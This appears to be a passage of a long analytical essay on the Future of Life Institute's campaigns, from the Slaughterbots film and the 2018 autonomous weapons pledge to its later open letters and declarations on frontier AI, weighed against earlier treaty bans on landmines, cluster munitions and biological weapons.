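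The landmine and cluster munitions treaties suggest a way to combine the two. Each begins with an absolute promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, and puts the exceptions in its definitions. The landmine treaty permits mines that vehicles set off. The cluster munitions treaty permits some shells that release fewer than ten explosives, provided that each explosive can, among other things, "detect and engage a single target object". The negotiators of 2008 treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a reason to allow it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons would have to persuade some of the same governments to treat this ability as a reason for a ban.

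### When stigma holds

A treaty can affect countries that never join it if it stigmatizes the weapon. Campaigners first connect the weapon with something people already condemn, as the landmine campaign did by comparing mines to weapons of mass destruction. A total ban then makes any use look like an offence, and governments outside the treaty start to find the weapon embarrassing. The United States did not join the landmine treaty, but in 2014 it promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula.

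Scharre and Lamberth doubt that embarrassment restrains armies during a war, and give more weight to fear of retaliation. Germany killed huge numbers of people with gas in the Second World War, but never used it against a power that could retaliate with gas. Bashar al-Assad gassed Syrians who had no way to retaliate. If Scharre and Lamberth are right, stigma would do little to stop the attackers in *Slaughterbots*, who don't fear retaliation because nobody knows who they are.

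The landmine treaty now shows how well stigma holds up when states face a military threat. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have left it, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not permit this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports new use, production and acquisition of mines, and at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020.

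The casualty figure is weaker evidence than the withdrawals that the stigma against mines is failing. It includes people hurt by other leftover explosives, and ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Most members have stayed in the treaty, but the five governments that left had accepted the ban for years and gave it up when they thought they might need mines against an invasion. Many of the governments now resisting rules on autonomous weapons already feel a similar threat.

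### FLI's preferred precedent

In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. His successor, Richard Nixon, became convinced that these weapons would make the United States less secure, and renounced them in 1969 without waiting for other countries. Britain helped start negotiations on the treaty that became the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Russell argues that the American and British governments have therefore already accepted the case against cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction, and hopes they will eventually apply it to autonomous weapons.

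Tegmark used the same example when FLI released the film. He told Cussins that the ban had created a powerful stigma, so that "despite treaty cheating, we have almost no bioterror attacks today". The precedent suits FLI because, in this account, scientists persuade a great power by appealing to its interests, without needing photographs of victims or a coalition of a thousand organisations. How well it fits depends on four points.

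Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his armed forces hardly needed. A disease acts slowly, is hard to aim and may infect the side that released it, and the United States already had nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are attractive because they are fast and can select their targets. The analogy with biological weapons is strongest for the film's swarms of tiny drones, which might help weak states and terrorists more than a superpower. It is weak for autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft, which only rich countries can afford.

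The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia each have a veto. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with military AI and warns that agreements without credible checks may do little for security. Autonomy is probably even harder to check. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a state could show inspectors a permitted weapon and update its software after they leave.

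The United States had biological weapons when Nixon renounced them, which shows that a government can give up weapons it already owns. In 2017 campaigners seemed to have an easier task, because no army owned the film's drones or had officers whose careers depended on them. That advantage has shrunk because armies now buy small attack drones in enormous numbers, and new software could make many of them more autonomous.

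*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) counts 189 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention and no withdrawals, a better record than the landmine treaty's. But Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation while he was president of Russia. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the treaty, and Russia accuses the United States. These accusations fit Tegmark's view in one respect, because governments treat biological weapons as a crime to deny rather than a capability to boast about. The rarity of bioterrorism is weaker evidence of stigma, because biological weapons are difficult to make and use, and terrorists have easier ways to kill. Small armed drones are much easier to build, so a stigma against them would have to work without that technical obstacle.

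The most important step toward the biological weapons ban was Nixon's decision to renounce the weapons, and a letter from scientists may have contributed to it. Thousands more scientists signed FLI's letter and pledge on autonomous weapons, but no president has renounced those weapons.

### What a handful of cases can establish

One successful ban is enough to disprove the claim that bans never work. The laser protocol shows that states can prohibit a weapon before it is in general use, and the landmine treaty shows that they can ban one without Russia, China or the United States. Neither case shows how likely another such ban is.

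Rosert and Sauer compared an unfinished campaign with two successful ones, but no failed ones. Failed campaigns may also have had simple messages and famous supporters, in which case those features would not explain success. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that they cannot say which factors matter most or which combination is enough. Scharre and Lamberth avoid part of this problem by including failed bans as old as the medieval popes' ban on the crossbow. But they have to judge how horrible and how useful each weapon seemed, and it is tempting to call a weapon useless because states agreed to ban it. They also admit that it is hard to say why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing him.

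The landmine treaty made the cluster munitions treaty easier to achieve, so the two are not independent evidence that the method works. A success also may not last. In 2020, Rosert and Sauer described the landmine treaty as one of the most effective in arms control, but five countries on Russia's border have since left it.

Comparisons with earlier bans are more useful for identifying obstacles than for estimating the campaign's chances of success. Horowitz and Macdonald expected disputes over definitions, as did Rosert and Sauer, and *Architecture Without an Architect?* identifies those disputes as a main cause of the slow progress since.

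### Russell's second thoughts

By the spring of 2022 Russell had reached some of the same conclusions from experience. He thought both sides had paid too much attention to whether autonomous weapons would hit the wrong people. When the United States and Britain argue that better targeting protects civilians, they assume armies will use the weapons much as they use piloted drones. But if more groups use them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even as each weapon becomes more accurate.

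Like Russell, Rosert and Sauer wanted campaigners to rely less on arguments about targeting errors, but they appealed to dignity rather than national self-interest. Russell's appeal failed with the American and British governments, which, if he read them correctly, wanted military superiority, also a form of self-interest. His essay does include two statements that offer some encouragement for the moral argument. In 2016 Roger Carr, the chairman of the arms company BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide to kill. A year later General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the American armed forces, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human lives. Neither statement changed American or British policy on a treaty.

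Russell also came to doubt that repeating the argument would help. He wrote that against such firm opposition, "continuing to state one's own position more energetically is unhelpful", especially when the other side controls the outcome. FLI had released its second film only months earlier. He concluded that policy advocacy, public outreach and private talks among experts had all achieved little so far. He now wanted the scientific societies in his own field to take official positions, as physicists, chemists and biologists had done on other weapons, starting with the 400,000-member Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers and the Association for Computing Machinery. A society's position could last longer than a list of signers because the society can debate it and write it into its rules, but it would not bind the governments that had rejected his earlier arguments.

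### A ban on small weapons only

Tegmark had tried a different approach in late 2019, when he invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. The guests included AI researchers and people with military, diplomatic and arms control backgrounds. When the discussion seemed to be making no progress, they considered a compromise that would allow autonomous weapons only above a minimum weight and explosive charge.

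The campaigners' model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Russell traces it to a bullet, designed by an engineer in Russia, that exploded after entering a soldier's body. Russian diplomats feared the bullet would start an arms race and called a meeting, where states agreed to ban exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. The ban covered small projectiles meant for individual soldiers but let armies keep their artillery shells.

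A minimum size for autonomous weapons would work in a similar way. Russell's argument about mass killing depends on small, cheap weapons. Bigger ones cost more and take up more room, so an attacker could buy and transport fewer. The major powers could still develop autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, without having to fear that a rival was secretly gaining an advantage in them.

Russell thought this would be better than nothing but "far from ideal". States would in effect accept that machines may decide whom to kill, and the campaign would lose the moral simplicity that he believed helped the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Manufacturers would press for lower limits as they learned to make cheaper and more agile weapons, and a black market would probably develop.

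Which weapons a minimum explosive charge would ban depends on where states set it. If they borrowed the 1868 rule's 400 grams, the film's drone, with three grams, would be illegal, but the Kargu-2, with about 1,400 grams, would be legal, even though Russell cites it as proof that autonomous weapons already exist. Technology can also make a fixed limit obsolete. Scharre and Lamberth judge that this happened to the 1868 rule, which states now follow only in spirit, and they advise that bans on new weapons should focus on what a weapon is for and avoid technical details.

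They do see one advantage in a limit on size, which is that outsiders can observe it. They suggest that states worried about swarms could therefore ban *all* small armed drones, including piloted ones, so that nobody would need to inspect the software. But such drones have since come to cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, and armies are unlikely to give them up now. A ban on only the autonomous ones would bring back the problem of telling them apart from piloted drones that look identical.

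## What campaigns on frontier AI took over

FLI had another reason to work on a weapons treaty. In November 2020, Aguirre called the governance of autonomous weapons "a dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He meant that governments would learn from negotiating, not that campaigners would learn from publicity. Since 2023, FLI and other groups have campaigned about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and have again relied on short texts with famous signers. But Aguirre wrote three years after *Slaughterbots* and two years after the pledge, and his remark does not show that either was meant as a rehearsal for these campaigns.

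### The dry-run argument

Aguirre wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* for effective altruists, some of whom, he suspected, thought the weapons were unimportant. He argued that autonomous weapons and AGI pose similar problems. Both invite a race that is easy to lose and very hard to win, because a country that stays out falls behind, while one that joins may end up in more danger. Governments and armies were certain to be involved in autonomous weapons, and governments were likely to be involved in AGI. People might lose the ability to predict or stop what either kind of system does. The danger would come from incompetence in early versions and from competence in later ones.

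He didn't expect the institutions needed to manage AGI to appear quickly. The OECD and the European Union were already working on AI rules, but such bodies deliberately left out military uses to make agreement easier. They therefore avoided the conflicts over national power that would matter most in a race for AGI, and that negotiators on autonomous weapons had to face.

Aguirre also thought weapons offered the easiest first success. When researchers voted on FLI's Asilomar principles for AI, the one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons received the most support. Polls showed that most of the public opposed such weapons too, and few companies were making money from weapons that a treaty might ban. If the military powers could not agree on these weapons, they would be unlikely to agree on something more valuable to them.

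FLI had discussed the idea with Scharre eight months earlier, in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020). The host, Lucas Perry, asked how the world could handle the subtler problems of advanced AI if it could not even agree that AI should not decide to kill. Scharre answered that the stakes with autonomous weapons were "certainly not existential", and that the particular rules might not matter much. But for anyone worried about later AI, he saw value in building "institutional muscle memory", because people who have reached one agreement know whom to call about the next. His example was Stop Killer Robots, which grew out of relationships formed in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

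### Objections to the argument

The commenter on Aguirre's post who doubted the film's scenario also made three objections to the dry run. One was that a ban would be the wrong thing to practise. "We don't want to lay the groundwork for a ban on AGI," the commenter wrote, but for developing it safely. Aguirre replied that governments would be practising how to decide together which decisions people may hand over to machines, and that they could still gain technical experience with defensive and non-lethal systems.

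The commenter also doubted that people had learned much from the landmine treaty about coordinating on AGI. Aguirre thought the Biological Weapons Convention was a better comparison and that people had learned something from it about governing a dangerous technology, but he didn't say what.

The last objection was that a first success would be hard to achieve on weapons. Defence companies and appeals to national security could create strong resistance, and it would grow as the weapons became more useful in battle. Civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity might be easier places to start. Aguirre answered that a precedent had to involve something armies wanted, and that an agreement on internet connectivity would prove little because, roughly speaking, "nobody cares".

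Aguirre had written that a treaty would set a precedent by recognising that cooperation serves everyone's interests. Another reader pointed out that countries can know this and still race, because each fears that the others will cheat. Aguirre agreed and apologised for writing unclearly. A weapons treaty would therefore be a useful precedent only if it included a way to make cooperation stable, such as inspections, but autonomous weapons are especially hard to inspect.

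When Aguirre posted the essay on a second forum, readers asked whether armies would matter much in the development of AGI. If AGI came out of ordinary commercial work, a treaty about warfare would be the wrong tool. Aguirre accepted that weapons governance would then set less of a precedent. Readers also suggested that a badly designed treaty would use up goodwill needed for later rules. He was less worried by this, because he thought one agreement usually makes the next easier.

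### How the argument has held up

Aguirre's premise that an autonomous weapons ban would be an easy first success has held up the worst of his premises. Six years after he wrote, CCW members still have not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument. Drones in Ukraine have shown that the commenter was right to expect more resistance as the weapons became more useful to militaries.

Civilian AI did turn out to be easier to agree on. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, although it only commits them to cooperate. The European Parliament passed the EU AI Act in March 2024. Neither needed a weapons treaty as a precedent. But Aguirre was right about how such agreements become possible, because the EU act does not cover military systems.

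The readers who expected AGI to come from commercial work were mostly right that companies would lead the race to build it. But since 2025 those companies have sold the same general-purpose models to the Pentagon, and Anthropic lost its place as a supplier partly over autonomous weapons. AGI and autonomous weapons are now more closely connected than Aguirre's critics expected.

The commenter's first objection, that nobody at FLI wanted to prepare for a ban on AGI, seemed obviously right in 2020. Five years later, FLI asked for a prohibition on AI even more powerful than AGI.

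### Four texts about frontier AI

FLI published its best-known open letter on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released the language model GPT-4. The signers asked AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. FLI staff explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that they were not asking for a halt to all AI research or to products already on the market. As it had with the pledge, FLI added that these answers did not necessarily represent the signers' views.

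Two months later, a different organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signers included Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion, because people found it hard to voice their concerns about the most severe risks.

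FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). In one 30-word sentence, the signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The sentence doesn't define superintelligence, but FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

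The signers described their request in different ways. Russell said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. The two descriptions are compatible if the conditions can be met soon, but if scientists cannot agree for decades, Russell's safety requirement amounts to a ban.

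The most recent of the four texts, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), is much longer, with 33 principles. FLI brought together churches, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive groups, who ratified the principles in New Orleans and published them on 4 March 2026. The principles include the prohibition on superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content and criminal penalties for some executives.

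| Text | Organiser | Main request | Addressed to | Well-known signers | Individual signatures | Do signers bind themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons pledge, July 2018 | FLI | Norms and laws against lethal autonomous weapons | Governments | Hassabis, Musk, Bengio | 2,400 at launch; 5,218 by August 2026 | Yes |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | FLI | A pause of at least six months in training the largest models | AI labs | Musk, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari | Over 30,000 by September 2023 | No |
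| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton | Over 350 at launch | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | Prohibition until two conditions are met | Nobody named; in practice governments | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry | Over 800 at launch; 134,015 in 2026 | No |
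| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | FLI and a coalition | 33 principles | Mostly lawmakers and AI companies | Bengio, Bannon, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader | Over 100 at launch | No explicit promise |

These totals are not strictly comparable. The Center for AI Safety verified its signers by email or personal contact. People could also sign the 2025 statement through the campaign group Eko. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, plex (2025) thought that those signatures counted towards the total despite lighter checks. Sources also disagree about how many people signed the pause letter. One group of researchers reported over 50,000 signatures within two months, but FLI said "more than 30,000" a year later. FLI's figure is safer, since an organiser has little reason to understate its support.

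### Why people signed the pause letter

Nobody seems to have interviewed a sample of the pledge's signers, but two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) interviewed signers of the pause letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signers whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signers from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. They asked about the letter, the state of AI and what should happen next.

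Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, didn't believe anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Most didn't share the letter's most apocalyptic fears either. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

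They signed because they wanted AI development to slow down and hoped that a public statement would help. Some thought it would give companies an excuse to be cautious without looking weak. Others wanted to reach regulators. "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will," said Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics. Many just wanted the public to pay attention. Their own worries included false information, lost jobs, the concentration of power and badly paid data work. Phillip Isola, who studies computer vision at MIT, was most concerned about countries adapting the models for war.

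The sample is small, and only about a quarter of those contacted took part. People with complicated reasons for signing may have been more willing to talk about them. Struckman and Kupiec also focused on early signers, whom FLI had approached personally weeks before publication, so the study shows little about the thousands who added their names later. But it shows that some eminent people sign texts they largely disagree with.

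That is a fairly minor problem for an open letter. If 30,000 people want AI to slow down for different reasons, their names are still evidence of widespread concern, though not of support for a six-month pause. It would be a much bigger problem for a pledge, because a person who skims a promise and signs it to attract attention may not remember later what it ruled out. At least two of the people quoted in the study, Andrew Barto and Benjamin Kuipers, had also signed the 2018 pledge, but Struckman and Kupiec do not report asking them about it.

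### What followed each text

The labs didn't pause. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop them, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". If he meant this, the request was partly a way to start a discussion, and it did that well. TIME's *Max Tegmark* credits the letter with helping to bring AI safety to public attention.

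Aguirre (2024) reviewed the first year after the letter in *The Pause Letter*. Companies had, if anything, sped up, but governments had become more active, and he listed an executive order from President Biden, the Bletchley Declaration and the EU AI Act. He concluded that safety would "have to be imposed from the outside". Aguirre did not claim that the letter had caused these measures, and that would be hard to show. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the letter, and the popularity of ChatGPT gave every government a reason to take an interest in AI. The letter may have added some urgency.

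The effect of the extinction statement is even harder to judge, because its signers didn't ask anyone to do anything specific. Its main effect was probably to let people talk about extinction without embarrassment. Once the heads of three leading labs had signed, a politician who raised the risk could cite them. All three labs continued to build more powerful systems, which was consistent with the statement.

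No country has prohibited superintelligence since October 2025. Researchers have drafted an international agreement that would implement such a ban. In September 2026, FLI welcomed calls from world leaders at the UN for pacing and coordination, but complained that the situation required practical solutions. Four days later, it reported on the New York forum where ministers called for talks on a weapons treaty, so FLI was pursuing both causes at the UN in the same week.

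The declaration is too recent to judge by its effect on law. FLI has made more progress with one of its less dramatic subjects, protecting children. Five days after the launch, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on training crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Officials must have begun planning this earlier, so the declaration probably didn't cause it.

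### What stayed the same

FLI still leads with famous names. Headlines about the weapons pledge in 2018 featured Musk, and in 2025 Bloomberg named Prince Harry before Hinton, one of the most cited scientists. The people behind the lists have hardly changed. Tegmark, Russell and Bengio signed both the weapons pledge and the 2026 declaration.

The texts have mostly been short. The pledge was under 300 words, and the two one-sentence statements are far shorter. A short text gives potential signers less to disagree with, but it also leaves more undefined. The pledge has no exact definition of the weapons it covers, and the 2025 statement includes no way to measure scientific consensus or public buy-in.

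FLI also continued to build its case around a race. In 2015 it was an arms race between countries. The pause letter's signers wrote of an "out-of-control race" between labs, and the declaration's signers reject a "race to replace" humans. Each time, the remedy is a rule that applies to everyone, because anyone who stopped alone would fall behind.

FLI sometimes used autonomous weapons as an example when campaigning on frontier AI. In June 2023, when an interviewer asked about the dangers of AI, Tegmark said that a UN report had described Turkish drones hunting down and killing people "in a fully autonomous mode" (NPR Illinois, 2023). The UN's evidence from Libya was weaker than that, but the example helped him make an abstract danger sound like something that had already happened.

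The clearest borrowing is the phrase "meaningful human control", which Stop Killer Robots had made its central demand. One of the declaration's principles has it as its title and uses it to mean that people should be able to understand, guide and override AI systems of every kind.

But the declaration's signers did not carry over the pledge's rule that nobody should ever delegate a decision to kill. The 2026 principles allow humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", with no exception for killing. The only weapons they mention are weapons of mass destruction, which AI must not be able to control. Aguirre's definition of that term would include the film's swarms, but most governments don't define it that way.

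### What changed

The most important change is that none of the four later texts commits its signers to anything comparable to the pledge. Musk broke no promise when he announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, although he had signed the pause letter that March.

Researchers could have pledged not to work on superintelligence until the conditions in the 2025 statement were met. That would have been a harder commitment than the weapons pledge, because many of the best-known AI researchers work on frontier systems, whereas few of the 2018 signers made weapons. If the 2023 extinction statement had been a promise, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei might well have refused to sign it, and without them it would have been much less persuasive.

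The 2025 signers also asked for a law first, one that would last until scientists and the public were satisfied, whereas the 2018 signers had promised to restrain themselves until governments made laws. The newer approach follows from Tegmark and Aguirre's view that companies in a race won't restrain themselves.

FLI sought many more signatures for its frontier AI campaigns than the 5,218 on the pledge. This was partly a return to an older method, since the 2015 weapons letter had 34,378 signatures, close to the pause letter's 30,000. The Statement on Superintelligence had more than 800 names at launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and later grew to 134,015. At that size the list is more like a petition, and readers learn little about AI from each additional name.

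The range of signers also widened. The organisations that signed the pledge were mainly technology firms, universities and AI societies, while those on the declaration include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Apart from FLI, only three organisations seem to have signed both: Ethagi, Globaïa and Odlum Global Strategies. FLI therefore built a new coalition instead of mobilising the old one. It still didn't check the entries very closely. Several organisations appear twice, and one entry reads "Self".

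The Project Liberty Institute supported the declaration but added a note that some of the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Such a note is a sensible answer to the problem Struckman and Kupiec found, because it lets a signer support a text in public without pretending to agree with all of it.

Polls became part of the launch. With the 2025 statement, FLI released an American survey in which 64 per cent thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed it was safe, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result by counting everyone who did not choose the status quo as an opponent of the race. The 64 per cent figure is a better measure of support for FLI's position.

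For the declaration, FLI surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February 2026, and 69 per cent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. According to FLI's *New Poll* (2026), respondents had to choose between pairs of opposing statements. This method can make opinions look firmer than they are. As with the polls on weapons, it would be useful to know how many would change their minds after reading that China was ahead.

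FLI had announced the 2015 letter and the pledge at AI conferences and shown the film alongside diplomatic talks. Its later launches did not depend on events organized by others. The 2025 statement came with a newsworthy poll, and the declaration followed a meeting that FLI had arranged. The intended audience had also shifted from diplomats and AI researchers, who could be reached at talks in Geneva and at conferences, to American voters, who have no comparable gathering.

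FLI turned to advertising to reach them. *Slaughterbots* and its 2021 sequel were fictional dramas about one kind of weapon, made to influence UN talks as well as the public. "Protect What's Human", a campaign that FLI launched in February 2026, will spend up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Its advertisements deal with harms that people may already have experienced, such as a child's attachment to a chatbot, so critics will find them harder to dismiss as science fiction. However, Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse FLI of "doomerism" that would help China.

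### Older sources for the same methods

Calling the film and the pledge a rehearsal for later AI campaigns would require evidence that FLI intended them as practice, or at least that it later did something differently because of them. Similarities between the campaigns are not enough, because campaigners had used most of these methods long before 2017.

The best-known model for a warning by scientists is the Russell–Einstein manifesto of July 1955. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote it with the support of Albert Einstein. Eleven people signed it, most of them Nobel laureates. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The extinction statement is much closer to this manifesto than to the pledge. In both, a few very prominent experts warned that their own field might destroy humanity, but did not promise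 to stop working in it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wanted AI researchers to have the conversations that nuclear scientists were having "before the creation of the atomic bomb".

FLI's own history also weakens the idea that the pledge was a rehearsal for the pause letter. FLI published its first open letter on AI, which concerned the safety of AI in general, in January 2015, six months before its first letter on weapons. If the pause letter had a rehearsal, the January 2015 letter is a more likely candidate than the pledge. 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work on AI and algorithmic news selection* traces the January letter, and a conference in Puerto Rico, to Tegmark's New Year's resolution to stop complaining about problems without trying to fix them.

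The landmine campaign, which had hundreds of member organisations, is the most likely model for a wide coalition, at least in form. FLI could easily have learned this approach from Stop Killer Robots, which inherited it from the landmine campaign and worked beside FLI for years. But American political campaigns also routinely bring churches and unions together, and the declaration's launch material does not credit the landmine campaign.

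| Method | Example outside the film and pledge | Used in the film or pledge? | Used in the frontier AI campaigns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent signers | Russell–Einstein manifesto, 1955 | Yes | Yes |
| Tens of thousands of signatures | FLI's weapons letter, 2015 | No | Pause letter and 2025 statement |
| Coalition of many kinds of organisation | Landmine campaign, 1990s | Only to a small extent | 2026 declaration |
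| Opinion polls | Stop Killer Robots, from 2018 | No | 2025 and 2026 |
| Promise by signers | KAIST's promise after the 2018 boycott | Yes | No |
| Fictional film | *The Day After*, 1983 | Yes | Not part of these four launches |

The pattern does not favour the claim that the earlier campaign was a rehearsal for the later ones. The features the pledge shares with the later texts also appear in the 1955 manifesto. The later launches lacked the two features that made the 2017 and 2018 efforts distinctive, the dramatised film and the signatories' promise.

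### What would show learning

FLI may have dropped the promise because it had learned from trying one, which would support the rehearsal claim. By 2023 it could see that the pledge had attracted far fewer people than the 2015 letter and that it had no way to check whether signers complied. But the explanation could be simpler. The 2023 letter was meant to reach labs that were already training large models, and FLI could hardly persuade their leaders to renounce their main business.

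The dates are slight evidence that FLI did not change its approach because of how the pledge's signers behaved. If their conduct had taught FLI not to rely on promises, the change should have come after the first serious disappointments. But Google removed its ban on weapons work only in February 2025, two years after the pause letter, and by then FLI had already gone back to asking others to act.

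The one-sentence statements may also have drawn more directly on recent open letters about AI than on the 2018 weapons pledge. Critics spent weeks arguing about the details of the pause letter, and two months later the Center for AI Safety published a statement with almost no details. FLI's 2025 statement was also one sentence long. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* presents the 2025 statement as building on earlier open letters about AI risk, including the center's own from 2023.

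The organisers' statements about their aims are suggestive but not conclusive. When FLI launched the pledge, Aguirre said he wanted AI to do good overall and not to lead to "a terrible arms race", according to Common Dreams (2018). He saw autonomous weapons as one part of a larger problem, which is consistent with the dry-run argument he made two years later, but he did not say that FLI was trying out a campaign method. Tegmark too was drawing a lesson about what governments can do when he cited the ban on biological weapons to VentureBeat.

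None of these organisers seems to have said publicly that the film or the pledge was practice for a campaign on frontier AI, or that a particular result from 2017 or 2018 changed how they wrote a later text. FLI's files could hold better evidence. A planning memo that contrasted the pledge's short list with the 2015 letter's and recommended leaving out the promise would be strong evidence, as would early drafts of the pause letter that contained a promise. Researchers could also interview people who worked on both campaigns, such as Aguirre, Tegmark and Emilia Javorsky. Javorsky helped with FLI's weapons podcast and Aguirre's essay, and later signed the declaration.

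Until someone produces such evidence, "rehearsal" is the wrong word for the film and the pledge. FLI's staff surely gained experience from them, and contacts among journalists, researchers and diplomats. But FLI was already using signed letters about AI before it took up weapons, and it kept campaigning on weapons after it turned to frontier AI. Aguirre's "dry-run" better describes the treaty talks, where governments are still practising.
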